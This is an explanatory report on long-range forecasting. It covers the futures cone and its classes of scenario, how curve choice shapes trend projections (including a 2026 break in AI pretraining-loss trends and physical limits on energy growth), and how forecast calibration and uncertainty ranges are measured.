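# Sorting possible futures by plausibility: projected, probable, plausible, possible and preposterous scenarios in long-range forecasting

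## The classes of futures and where they come from

Futures studies examines what may happen in the future, mostly for governments, armies and companies that have to plan. Its practitioners collect ideas about the future and sort them by what would have to be true for each to happen, but they rarely try to predict what will happen. The usual classes are projected, probable, plausible, possible and preposterous. The scheme has spread to military planning, health policy and design through a diagram called the futures cone, which widens from the present and shows the classes as nested zones.

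Scenarios for transport in 2200 illustrate the five classes. A projected scenario continues today's trends, with more car journeys and flights each decade and batteries replacing petrol at the present rate until few petrol engines remain. A probable scenario stays close to those trends, with people still travelling mostly by road, rail and air, but somewhat more or less than the trends imply. A plausible scenario has magnetically levitated trains running between continents through tubes with the air pumped out. Engineers understand the principles, but nobody has built such a line. A possible scenario includes the transporter from *Star Trek*, which would take a traveller apart in one place and reassemble them in another by means nobody knows. A preposterous scenario includes a car that runs forever without fuel, which would break the law of conservation of energy.

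Each of these is a scenario, meaning a description of one way the future could go, usually one of a set and usually without a probability. A forecast states what will happen, or how likely something is, by a given date. Erich Jantsch's 1967 definition, which appears in *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, requires a probabilistic statement made with relatively high confidence. In *Alternative World Scenarios for a New Order of Nations* (1993), Charles Taylor, a futurist at the US Army War College, also distinguished forecasts from predictions. For him, "it will rain tomorrow" is a prediction, a 60 percent chance of rain is a forecast, and a scenario is neither. This report counts both statements about rain as forecasts, since anyone can score them afterwards. A projection extends a trend on the assumption that it continues, and it becomes a forecast only when someone adds that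 the assumption will hold. The horizon is how far ahead any of these reaches, so a scenario written in 2026 about transport in 2200 has a horizon of 174 years.

The most widely copied definitions of the classes come from Joseph Voros, a foresight analyst and teacher at Swinburne University of Technology. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) defines the projected future as the continuation of present trends. It is the only class with a single member, although people who choose different trends will project different futures. A probable future is likely because it stays close to those trends. A plausible future is one that present knowledge of nature and society does not rule out. It may still be unlikely, for example because it depends on new infrastructure, funding and the agreement of several governments.

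A possible future, in the narrow sense used from here on, depends on knowledge that nobody has yet, and that knowledge may turn out to rule it out. Voros's example is warp drive, the faster-than-light engine of *Star Trek*. Trevor Hancock, a public health specialist and futurist, uses the transporter beam as his example in *We face alternative health futures* (2019). He calls it possible but implausible, and describes the plausible as a narrower band within the possible.

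A preposterous future could happen only if established science were wrong. Established science means findings tested so widely that a conflicting claim is presumed wrong until strong evidence shows otherwise. Voros defines the class more broadly, to include any future that people judge ridiculous or say will never happen. He created it after meeting audiences who refused, sometimes vehemently, even to consider certain ideas. Ridicule alone is weaker evidence than conflict with established science, because an idea can sound absurd without breaking any law of nature.

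The labels vary by author. Josie Chambers, a researcher at Utrecht University, lists projected, plausible, possible and preposterous futures but not probable ones, and treats preferable futures separately in *Around the future in eighty worlds*. Other four-class versions drop "plausible" and use "probable" for changes that known science allows but nobody has yet made, although the word describes likelihood rather than knowledge. Below, "plausible" covers such changes and "probable" means likely. Older lists have no projected class and count the continuation of trends as probable, which is why Hancock (2019), in *Futures thinking can pay off*, could write that the probable future may not be likely.

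### From a list to a cone

In the 1970s, futurists spoke of possible, probable and preferable futures. Norman Henchey, a Canadian futurist, added "plausible" as a fourth class in a 1978 article. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) traces the first cone diagram of the future to a group inside the US Department of Defense, most likely in late 1986. Taylor published it four years later.

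Taylor (1990), in *Creating Strategic Visions*, presented the "Cone of Plausibility" as a teaching tool for officers, most of whom had only ever planned days, weeks or months ahead. The cone stands upright with its narrow end at the present. Slices across it, called focus planes, mark the planning dates (2005 and 2020 in the main diagram). Each officer chose a current trend, researched it over several weeks, and traced its consequences step by step to a date fifteen years away. The cone contains four scenarios, each with its own dominant "driver" trend: technological, political, economic or sociological. A second cone opens into the past, so officers could follow a trend back to its origin.

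Taylor considered a scenario plausible if a planner could follow logical steps from today to the planning date and back again. Taylor placed events that would break this chain outside the cone as wild cards. In 1990 these included a major war, a natural disaster, a worldwide depression and the Soviet Union's becoming a democracy. If one of them happened, Taylor expected it to overwhelm the scenarios until planners could establish a new baseline. Within fourteen months of the monograph's date, the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Taylor rewrote the scenarios for the 1993 edition and advised planners to update them at least every five years.

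The word "plausible" is also ambiguous when applied to wild cards. Taylor called them implausible "from today's perspective", but a war or a depression is plausible by Voros's definition because it contradicts nothing known about nature or society. Later writers avoided this problem by defining a wild card separately from the classes, as an event thought unlikely that would change a great deal if it happened. A wild card can therefore belong to any class beyond the probable. *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) gives an asteroid striking the Earth as an example of a plausible wild card and very fast travel between the stars as an example of a possible one.

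Hancock and Clement Bezold combined Henchey's list with the cone in 1994, in an article on the future of health that grew out of a consultation for the World Health Organization. They laid the cone on its side, with time running from left to right, and drew the probable, plausible and possible futures as nested zones. Their time axis had a short term of one to three years and a medium term without dates. Taylor's cone reached thirty years. Both cones were for planning within a working lifetime, whereas people now apply the classes to spans of centuries.

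Voros adopted the 1994 version in 2000. In his 2001 primer, "possible" was still the outermost class, so it included both warp drive and ideas that break accepted physical laws. By 2017 he had separated the two by adding a preposterous class. He named the border between possible and preposterous after the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the futurist James Dator, who both urged people to think beyond it. He placed the projected future at the centre, whereas the primer had treated it as the most likely member of the probable class. He called everything after the present moment "potential", including futures that lie outside the cone because nobody has imagined them. For a few years he also used an eighth class, the "predicted" future that someone claims will happen, but he dropped it because it tended to close people's minds to other futures.

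### Judgements made in the present

Voros insists that the classes are subjective judgements about ideas, made at a particular moment. A label such as "plausible" is therefore incomplete without a record of who made the judgement and when. An engineer and a banker may class the same tube railway differently because they know different things.

He also asks readers to treat the classes as nested sets. In the diagram, the probable zone lies inside the plausible and the plausible inside the possible, but the definitions nest less neatly. More car journeys in 2200 would require no undiscovered knowledge and would strike nobody as ridiculous, so the continuation of a trend hardly fits the wording for "possible" or "preposterous". Sorters can handle this by naming each idea after the innermost zone that holds it. They start at the centre, ask whether continuing trends would bring the idea about,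 and move outward only when the answer is no.

An idea can change class because each judgement is made at a particular time. The standard example is the Moon landing. In Voros's primer, a landing was President Kennedy's preferred future in 1961, and it was possible but not yet plausible because the knowledge to achieve it did not exist. Scientists and engineers produced that knowledge during the 1960s, so the landing became plausible, then probable, and happened in 1969. In the 2017 account, Voros instead starts the landing among the preposterous ideas and moves it through most of the classes.

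Whether the Moon landing was only possible in 1961, as Voros holds, or already plausible depends on what counts as knowledge. The laws of motion and gravity that govern a lunar flight were nearly three centuries old, and a rocket had already carried a man into orbit. Engineers did not yet know how to build a large enough rocket, join two craft in space, or land one on an unfamiliar surface. If "knowledge" includes this know-how, Voros is right. If it means an understanding of nature, the landing was already plausible, and the Apollo programme made it probable. The second reading fits the definitions above better, since a plausible future may include things that nobody has yet done. Much of the disagreement about which distant technologies are plausible depends on the same choice between meanings of "knowledge".

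Henchey's fourth class, the preferable, concerns what ought to happen, while the other classes concern what will, could or might happen. It therefore depends on values as well as evidence, and a preferable future can lie anywhere in the cone. Nearly everyone may prefer a world without road deaths in 2200, but which of the other classes it belongs to depends on whether better vehicles, a ban on driving or some unknown invention is supposed to bring it about. Hancock found that people shown a scenario of decline or collapse dislike it but still find it plausible, even quite likely, while many find a "green" transformation attractive but doubt that it will come.

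Calling a future preferable also requires saying who prefers it. Chambers recalls that while the Moon landing was Kennedy's dream, civil rights activists objected to spending millions on it when many Americans could not afford food or housing. Achieving the landing did not settle that argument.

### Disputes over the diagram

Gall and colleagues compared fourteen versions of the cone, from Taylor's 1993 diagram to one of 2021. All fourteen show time running in one direction and the range of futures widening, and most distinguish levels of probability. But nine of the eleven features the team identified vary from cone to cone.

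Some of the variation between cones changes what the labels mean. In a 1999 cone for health planners, the "most likely" future and the extrapolated one are different points, whereas Voros allows the projected future to count as the most probable. One design book puts preferable futures where the probable and the plausible meet, a cone for teaching about climate change puts them between the plausible and the possible, and Voros's cone has them span every class. The team chose its examples by hand and does not call them representative, so the comparison shows that versions differ but not how common each one is. Readers still have reason to check the definitions under any cone before relying on its labels.

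Gall and colleagues propose a revised cone that keeps the classes but changes most of what surrounds them. Crooked paths lead from the present to each scenario, and several paths may end at the same one. Wild cards become events that change a path's direction. The outer border is porous. Arrows run back from imagined futures to the present, since hopes and fears affect what people do now. Preferable futures are labeled with the group that prefers them and its reasons. The team also adds black swans, its term for scenarios of very low probability and high impact, and "unknown unknowns", which nobody can anticipate. The sides of the cone flare outward because every point along a path opens a new cone. The team reports that versions of the cone worked well with people outside the field, but gives no measurements.

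Alireza Hejazi, an independent foresight researcher, argues in *Addressing the Limitations of the Futures Cone* (2025) that even the revised cone assumes linear time and leaves out the feedback between events. He adds that the cone's tidy zones give planners the false impression that they have covered everything. He also argues that the cone treats futures as passive results, neglecting human decisions, and may encourage people to fixate on the future they already expect.

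These objections differ in strength. Hejazi supports the one about time partly with quantum physics and religious traditions of cyclical time, neither of which has much bearing on whether a tube railway needs a new discovery. The Moon landing depended on a political decision and a decade of deliberate work, which shows that users of the cone need not neglect human agency. The warning about false completeness is more serious, because a planner who sees five labelled zones can easily forget that other futures exist, even though Voros says that unimagined futures lie outside the cone. Hejazi bases the objection about bias on general research into confirmation bias and anchoring, the tendency to lean too heavily on the first information one receives, and not on studies of people using the cone.

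His replacement, the Adaptive Futures Mesh, is a network whose nodes represent established trends, identified risks and unknown unknowns. Planners score each node for how predictable it is, how much disruption it could cause and how much influence they have over it, then run small experiments and revise the network as results come in. In Hejazi's example, a company planning its climate strategy to 2030 with the cone might concentrate on plausible carbon taxes. With the mesh it might also map water conflicts and the release of methane from thawing permafrost, and invest in ways to capture the gas. A careful user of the cone could have listed those too, as plausible futures or wild cards, so what the mesh adds is the routine of scoring and revision. The scores don't cover what would have to be true for an outcome to happen, so a planner who wanted to know that would still need the classes.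 Hejazi acknowledges that the mesh has not yet been tested empirically.

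## Projected futures: present trends continued

Planners who sort ideas with the futures cone start at its centre, with the projected future. It seems the easiest class to fill because it needs only a record of the past and a way of extending it. Planners also call it the baseline, or business as usual, and judge other futures by how far they depart from it. For example, a transport ministry can estimate what a new railway would achieve only by comparing a future with the railway to one without it.

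Projecting a trend forward also means assuming that the conditions supporting it will last. The number of flights can rise by 3 per cent every year to 2060 only if fuel stays affordable, airports get permission for new runways, and governments do not ration air travel. Analysts rarely list such conditions, because they held throughout the period studied and their effect does not show in the data.

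### Choosing a variable, a period and a curve

Extending a trend also involves choices that a finished chart seldom shows, such as which variable to project. World energy use has risen for decades while the energy used per unit of economic output has fallen, so one analyst can project growth and another decline from the same statistics. Even a single variable may be defined in more than one way. The direct method of counting energy records the electricity that a wind farm delivers. The older substitution method records the fuel that a power station would have burned to produce that electricity, which contains about two and a half times as much energy. The gap between the two totals widens as wind and solar power grow, so the choice of method affects the slope of the trend as well as its level.

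A projection also depends on the period used to measure the trend. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the growth of AI's electricity demand at 12.7 per cent a year since 2015 and 15 per cent a year over the last five years. Projected demand in 2050 is 27 times its 2024 level at the longer-term rate and 49 times at the more recent one.

The third choice is which curve to fit. A straight line adds the same amount every year. An exponential adds the same percentage, so the yearly additions keep growing. An S-curve starts out like an exponential, is nearly straight halfway up, and levels off as it nears a ceiling. Its percentage growth rate is r(1 − P/K), where P is the present level, K the ceiling and r the initial rate. At one hundredth of the ceiling, an S-curve still grows at 99 per cent of its initial rate, so an analyst with only early data can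 hardly tell that a ceiling exists.

Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, fitted a straight line and an exponential to sixty yearly figures for world energy use, which rose from 4.95 terawatts (trillion watts) in 1965 to 20.16 in 2024. The line rises by 0.244 terawatts a year and the exponential by 2.01 per cent a year. Each accounts for 98.7 per cent of the variation in the data, and a formal comparison did not show that either fits better. The table below extends both from the 2024 figure, alongside an S-curve that passes through the 1965 and 2024 figures and levels off at 40 terawatts. That ceiling is arbitrary, since an S-curve with any ceiling above the 2024 figure can pass through the same two points.

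| Year | Straight line (terawatts) | S-curve (terawatts) | Exponential (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2050 | 27 | 28 | 34 |
| 2100 | 39 | 37 | 93 |
| 2200 | 63 | 40 | 690 |
| 3000 | 258 | 40 | 6.7 billion |

The line and the S-curve stay close together until 2100, when the exponential is more than twice as high as either. The split comes from different interpretations of the past record. The straight line's yearly rise of 0.244 terawatts was 4.9 per cent of the 1965 total but only 1.2 per cent of the 2024 total, which implies that percentage growth has been slowing for sixty years. The exponential implies that it has held steady, apart from shocks such as the 2009 recession and the 2020 pandemic. Gurovich gives the exponential's growth rate a margin of only 0.03 percentage points either way, but that margin, like most error bands, assumes that the curve is the right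 one.

Gurovich also objects to the exponential because it rises every year, whereas energy use sometimes falls. An upward-sloping straight line rises every year too, so the objection does not favour either. An argument about causes can justify choosing one curve over another. An exponential suits growth that feeds on itself, as when profits from one factory pay for the next. A straight line suits a process with a fixed capacity, such as a shipyard that launches ten vessels a year, and an S-curve suits anything with an upper bound, such as the share of households that own a telephone. An analyst who picks a curve because it fits well is making a causal claim without defending it.

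### The surprise-free projection

Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener built the best-known projection of the 1960s in their book *The Year 2000: A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-three Years*. Muehlhauser (2017), who studied the record of long-range forecasting for a philanthropic funder, ranks it among the most famous and respected products of professional futurism. Kahn and Wiener also set out the framework in an article for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

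Kahn and Wiener began with thirteen long-term trends. The blog post *The Year 2000* (2021), named after their book, lists several of them: population growth, the growth of cities, the spread of literacy, the shrinking importance of farming and then of manufacturing as occupations, a rising capacity for mass destruction, and an increasing pace of change. They continued all the trends together and called the result the "surprise-free" projection. They then worked out "canonical variations", in which the world departs from that projection in various directions.

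They did not offer the projection as a prediction. They called it "surprise-free" because it matched their own expectations in 1967 and would not surprise a reader who shared their assumptions. They expected the following decades to bring surprises, and a third of a century without any would have been surprising. Patheos' *What will life be like . . . in the year 2000?* makes the same point for later readers, who might take the name to mean that the projection was reliable. Even if each of thirteen trends had a 90 per cent chance of continuing, independently of the others, the chance of all thirteen continuing would be only about one in four.

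The projection gave readers a common starting point for asking what would have to change for a variation to come about. Its weakness was that it covered only what Kahn and Wiener thought worth including. Their book does not discuss running out of natural resources because, as Patheos notes, it came out before people worried much about the problem. They also imagined that East Germany would prosper moderately and attract young West Germans by its austerity and discipline, but the country ceased to exist in 1990.

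### A trend that broke in 2026

A recent example from AI shows how quickly a steady trend can fail, and how much the failure depends on what analysts measure. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and a lower loss means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every word, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results.

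*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the loss of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes a chart with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year before that point and by 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text therefore rose by about 2 per cent a year before the break and about 17 per cent a year after it.

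An analyst who extended the 2022–2025 trend in January 2026 was therefore wrong almost immediately. By mid-November, loss on the steeper line had fallen as much as it would have in more than five years on the old trend.

The size of the break depends on the fit. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of roughly four to ten times. Two indexes of what finished models can do, one from the research group Epoch AI and one from METR, show no matching change of pace in 2026. METR researchers hypothesize that models have also been getting better at using long written-out reasoning, which could raise their test scores in years when loss hardly moves.

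Kaplan (2026), writing for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, makes the related point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant, and that Anthropic's gains from that stage barely showed in its loss figures. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's and on different data.

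The two kinds of measure changed pace at different times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that several measures of capability sped up when developers introduced models trained to reason at length, while an index built from a coding test with only five attempts and no outside tools followed a single straight line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss was almost the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4, which came out nearly three years earlier. Someone who tracked only loss would have projected almost no improvement during a period of rapid progress.

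Analysts also disagree about the cause. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the measurement, because OpenAI's test sample is small and the company changed how it divides text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but does not rule it out. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives the more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it fixed the problem, two years of accumulated research took effect together.

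These explanations lead to different projections from the same thirteen models. If gw is right, the steep line will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, and a fair long-run trend would average the slow and fast years. If something lasting changed in February 2026, the steep line is the new baseline. Four more years at the old rate would raise the typical probability of the right answer by about 9 per cent, and four years at the new rate would raise it by about 87 per cent. The data stop too soon after the break to show which explanation is right, but gw's has the advantage of relying on events that OpenAI's own staff had described in public.

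### Running a trend for centuries

Over decades a wrong curve makes a projection inaccurate. Over centuries it can make it physically impossible. Suppose people use an amount N of energy each year and this grows by a fraction g annually. After t years they use N(1 + g)^t. To find when use reaches some limit L, set the two equal, divide both sides by N and take logarithms:

t = ln(L/N) / ln(1 + g)

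People now use about 20 terawatts of power. Sunlight delivers about 174,000 terawatts to the Earth, which reflects some 30 per cent and absorbs the remaining 122,000, about 6,100 times present use. If energy use kept growing by 1 per cent a year, in about 880 years (ln 6,100 / ln 1.01) it would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Sun's whole output is about 19 trillion times present use, but the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the multiple, so energy use would equal that output in about 3,100 years.

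Growing use reaches such enormous limits so soon because the time it takes depends on the logarithm of the limit. At 1 per cent growth, use doubles every 70 years, so doubling the limit adds only 70 years. Fusion reactors could in principle burn deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the oceans hold enough for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. At 1 per cent growth, by their formula, it would run out in about 1,900 years. An error in the estimated stock hardly changes that date, whereas doubling the growth rate roughly halves the time.

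In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev projected humanity's energy use forward from 4 terawatts, assuming growth of 1 per cent a year. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu, 2024) quotes his result that energy use would match the Sun's output in 3,200 years and that of 100 billion similar stars in 5,800 years. Kardashev conceded that the figures looked extremely high but saw no reason for growth to slow. He used them to define three types of civilisation, with energy use on the scale of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Astronomers have since searched for the waste heat of "Dyson spheres", swarms of collectors that would capture a star's entire light, but have confirmed none.

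Energy use has grown faster than the 1 per cent a year that Kardashev assumed in 1964. It rose from his figure of 4 terawatts to 20 in about sixty years, a fivefold increase that would have taken 162 years at 1 per cent. Restarting his calculation from today's level therefore moves the date at which energy use matches the Sun's output about a century earlier.

#### Waste heat

Energy use on Earth would overheat the planet before it matched the sunlight, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Heat from coal, uranium or fusion adds to what the planet receives from the Sun, and Earth can shed it only by radiating more, which requires a higher temperature. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if people add heat D to absorbed sunlight A, the temperature rises from T₀ to T₀(1 + D/A)^¼. The heat from present energy use raises the temperature by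 about a hundredth of a degree. If D equaled A, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to about 69°C.

Nachtrieb and Smith use this relation to find when the surface would reach the boiling point of water, which they call the Kelvin limit. The table shows when this would happen at several growth rates, starting now from 20 terawatts and an average temperature of 15°C.

| Yearly growth | One degree of warming from waste heat | Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | Surface reaches 100°C | Energy use equals the Sun's output |
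|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 890 years | 1,750 years | 1,870 years | 6,130 years |
| 1% | 450 years | 880 years | 940 years | 3,070 years |
| 2% | 220 years | 440 years | 470 years | 1,540 years |
| 3% | 150 years | 295 years | 315 years | 1,030 years |

The warming columns probably understate the temperature rise, because they keep the planet's reflectivity and greenhouse effect constant, although a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2025), the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam examined how rising heat affects living things and liquid water. They concluded that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years if energy use grew by around 1 per cent a year. The physicist Tom Murphy used the same physics in *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022) to argue that energy growth at recent rates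 has to end within a few centuries.

Solar power on Earth is also limited. It adds little heat, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the ground anyway, but panels cannot collect more sunlight than reaches the planet. Every energy source on Earth therefore has a limit of the same order of magnitude, and only moving energy use off the planet would raise it.

Nachtrieb and Smith warn that AI could bring these dates much closer by raising the growth of electricity use from 3 to 15 per cent a year. If all energy use grew at 15 per cent, it would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs in about sixty years. But AI used only 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use. Applying AI's growth rate to all energy use means projecting the whole economy from five years of data on a small sector, so the warning is more useful as an example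 of the danger of a short fitting period than as a description of the next sixty years.

#### Limits beyond the Earth

A civilisation that spread through space could keep growing for longer, until the speed of light stopped it. Nachtrieb and Smith imagine it filling a sphere and using the light of every star inside. Its energy use would rise with the cube of the radius, so for energy use to grow by 1 per cent a year, the radius would have to grow by a third of a per cent a year. At a radius of 300 light years, the edge would have to advance at the speed of light, so growth at that rate would become impossible. The civilisation would reach this limit well before Kardashev's 5,800 years were up, because his final figure requires the output of 100 billion stars and the Milky Way is around 100,000 light years across.

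A companion paper to the one by Haqq-Misra and colleagues, also titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024), treats starlight as a general constraint. Its "luminosity limit" is the starlight available in whatever region a civilisation occupies. Earth today is far below the limit, and so are all ten of the team's scenarios for the next thousand years. The paper concludes that energy use and expansion into space need not rise together, although Kardashev's scale assumes they do. It allows that some ways of drawing energy from a star might exceed the luminosity limit, in which case the available mass would set the bound. The ten scenarios are weak evidence about what will happen, since the team selected them for self-consistency, but they show that a long future without the growth Kardashev's scale assumes is easy to describe.

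Gurovich reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Heat rules out the 2 per cent exponential over the long run. On the straight line that fits equally well, energy use would take half a million years to equal the sunlight that Earth absorbs and 1.6 quadrillion years, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe, to equal the Sun's output. Gurovich calls this absurd and treats it as a failure of the linear model, but it is absurd only if a civilisation must one day use a whole star's output. Otherwise, the line describes a world that never does so, which would also help to explain why astronomers have found no Dyson spheres, although their absence is equally consistent with there being no other civilisations nearby.

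### Whether an economy can outgrow its energy use

A common reply to these calculations is that the economy can keep growing after energy use levels off. People pay for music, software, medical advice and well-designed chairs, and the value of such things need not rise in step with the energy used to provide them. Physics limits how much power people can use, but not the value they attach to what they buy.

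The record partly supports the reply. World energy use grew by 2.1 per cent a year between 1964 and 2024 on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, while economic output grew by a little over 3 per cent. Energy use per unit of output therefore fell by roughly 1 per cent a year. For output to keep growing at 2 per cent a year with no increase in energy use, energy use per unit of output would have to fall about twice as fast, indefinitely.

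Growth on a fixed energy supply becomes difficult to sustain if it never stops. After 500 years of 2 per cent growth, output is 20,000 times larger, so each unit must use one twenty-thousandth of the energy it uses today. After a thousand years the factor is 400 million. Heating a room, smelting steel and moving a person between cities all require a minimum amount of energy. Suppose engineers eventually cut the energy needed for such physical goods to a tenth of today's level. Even if these goods made up the whole of today's economy, they would be only about 0.05 per cent of output after 500 years, and the rest of output would have to require almost no energy.

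Murphy regards that outcome as incoherent. Energy would be indispensable and limited in supply, yet so cheap that one person's income could buy a large part of it, and its owners would surely charge more. The argument has force but is not conclusive. Food is indispensable too, yet farming has shrunk from the largest part of most economies to one or two per cent of output in the richest. Prices depend on the cost of supplying the last unit as well as on how much people need the first. No law of nature sets a minimum share of output for energy, so no one can show that an economy growing on constant energy is impossible in the way that using 6.7 billion terawatts on Earth is.

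On this reply, the projection of economic output can therefore still hold, but the projection of energy use fails. The reply also adds the assumption that energy per unit of output can keep falling for centuries at twice the pace of the past sixty years, which would itself be a break with the trend.

### When the projected future is impossible

Over short horizons, it is reasonable to draw the projected future inside the other zones. Energy use that grows by 2 per cent a year reaches about 30 terawatts in the mid-2040s, and nothing known rules that out. If the same trend continued until about 2500 and all the energy were used on Earth, it would heat the planet enough to boil its water, killing everyone and ending the trend. Reaching Kardashev's galaxy-wide figure on this trend would require exceeding the speed of light, so it meets the strictest definition of preposterous, a conflict with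 established science. The classes are not nested at these horizons, because one future can be both projected and preposterous.

Naming each idea after the innermost zone that holds it therefore works badly for extended trends. A sorter who first asks whether continuing trends would bring an idea about will answer yes for 6.7 billion terawatts in the year 3000, label it projected, and never ask whether it could happen. The practice mixes two kinds of label. "Projected" describes how somebody arrived at a future, while "plausible", "possible" and "preposterous" describe what would have to be true for it to happen, so an extended trend needs a label of each kind.

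The formula for t gives a quick test for projections of energy use on Earth. The growth rate in per cent multiplied by the horizon in years cannot go much above 900. Growth of 1 per cent for 300 years passes easily, and 3 per cent for 400 years fails. The result also depends on the curve. If energy use instead followed the straight line through the same sixty years of data, it would take about 7,000 years to warm the surface by one degree and half a million years to match the absorbed sunlight. Labelling an estimate for the year 3000 "projected" is therefore not enough without stating the curve, because the choice of curve determines whether the estimate is possible.

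A trend that fails the test must change at some point. If 2 per cent growth on Earth cannot last until 2500, it will end before then, but the calculation does not show whether the cause will be efficiency, a falling population, expansion into space or disaster.

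## Probable futures: how wide the range is and how forecasts have fared

Judging whether a future is probable requires knowing how far events could end up from the projected line, as well as the line itself. The line gives only one value for each year, and the actual value will almost never match it exactly. The best evidence of how far off it could be is how far earlier forecasts missed.

### What a probability claims

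Suppose a transport planner gives a 70 per cent chance that more people will fly in 2040 than fly today. The number may express a degree of belief, roughly the odds at which the planner would accept a bet. It may also express a frequency, meaning that about seven in ten such forecasts come true. Nobody can observe a frequency for 2040, which will happen only once, but anyone can count how often the planner's 70 per cent forecasts have come true.

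Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. To check it, a scorer gathers all the forecasts made at 70 per cent, sees whether about 70 per cent came true, and does the same for other percentages. A forecaster whose 90 per cent forecasts come true only 70 per cent of the time is overconfident. One miss proves little, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects three misses in every ten forecasts made at 70 per cent. Even with a hundred independent forecasts at that level, a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a one-in-three chance of scoring outside the range of about 65 to 75. Forecasts that fail together are an even weaker test, as when the 2020 pandemic spoiled many travel forecasts at once.

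A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A useful forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. The Brier score measures both calibration and this ability. If f is the stated probability, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (f − x)², so lower is better. A 90 per cent forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

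### From a line to a range

For quantities with yearly records, forecasters can use past errors to turn a projected line into a range with probabilities. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of technologies such as solar panels, memory chips and industrial chemicals. They used the natural logarithm of cost, which falls in a straight line when cost falls by a steady percentage. Their model is a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm changes each year by a fixed amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, is the yearly volatility. Each shock is permanent, so after a shock that raises the cost, the expected decline continues from the higher level instead of returning to the old line.

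A forecaster who extends such a trend goes wrong partly because of shocks still to come. The variances of independent shocks add up, so over τ years they contribute K²τ to the variance of the error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m past years of data, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. Any mistake in it repeats every year, so its effect on the error grows in proportion to τ and its effect on the variance in proportion to τ², which contributes K²τ²/m. The total variance of the error after τ years is:

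K²(τ + τ²/m)

For a technology with K = 0.15, the figure for solar panels, and 20 years of data, the variance after 10 years is 0.0225 × (10 + 5), or 0.34, and the standard deviation is 0.58. Since these are logarithms, one standard deviation means a factor of e^0.58, or about 1.8. The actual cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between the projected cost divided by 1.8 and multiplied by 1.8. After 100 years the variance is 0.0225 × (100 + 500), or 13.5, and the factor is about 39. Future shocks alone would give a factor of only 4.5. The rest comes from uncertainty about the drift, which matters more than the shocks once the horizon is longer than the record.

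Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For each year in the records of 53 technologies, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. They then compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because shocks tend to come in runs, with one year of unusually fast progress often following another. When Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, the model matched the errors at nearly every horizon they tested. The table applies both versions to the example above.

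| Horizon | Factor either side of the projected cost, simple formula | Factor with shocks that come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 years | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 50 years | 7.3 | 15 |
| 100 years | 39 | 150 |

A forecast can be confident about the direction of change even when the range of likely values is wide. Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much or more in 2030. Their figures place the middle of the range for 2030 at about 15 cents, with a two-in-three chance of a price between 5 and 42 cents.

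Volatility differs a great deal between technologies. K is 0.02 for milk production in the United States and 0.83 for DNA sequencing. With 20 years of data, the simple formula gives a factor of only 1.6 for milk after a century. Technologies whose costs fall fast also tend to be volatile, so they are usually the hardest to forecast.

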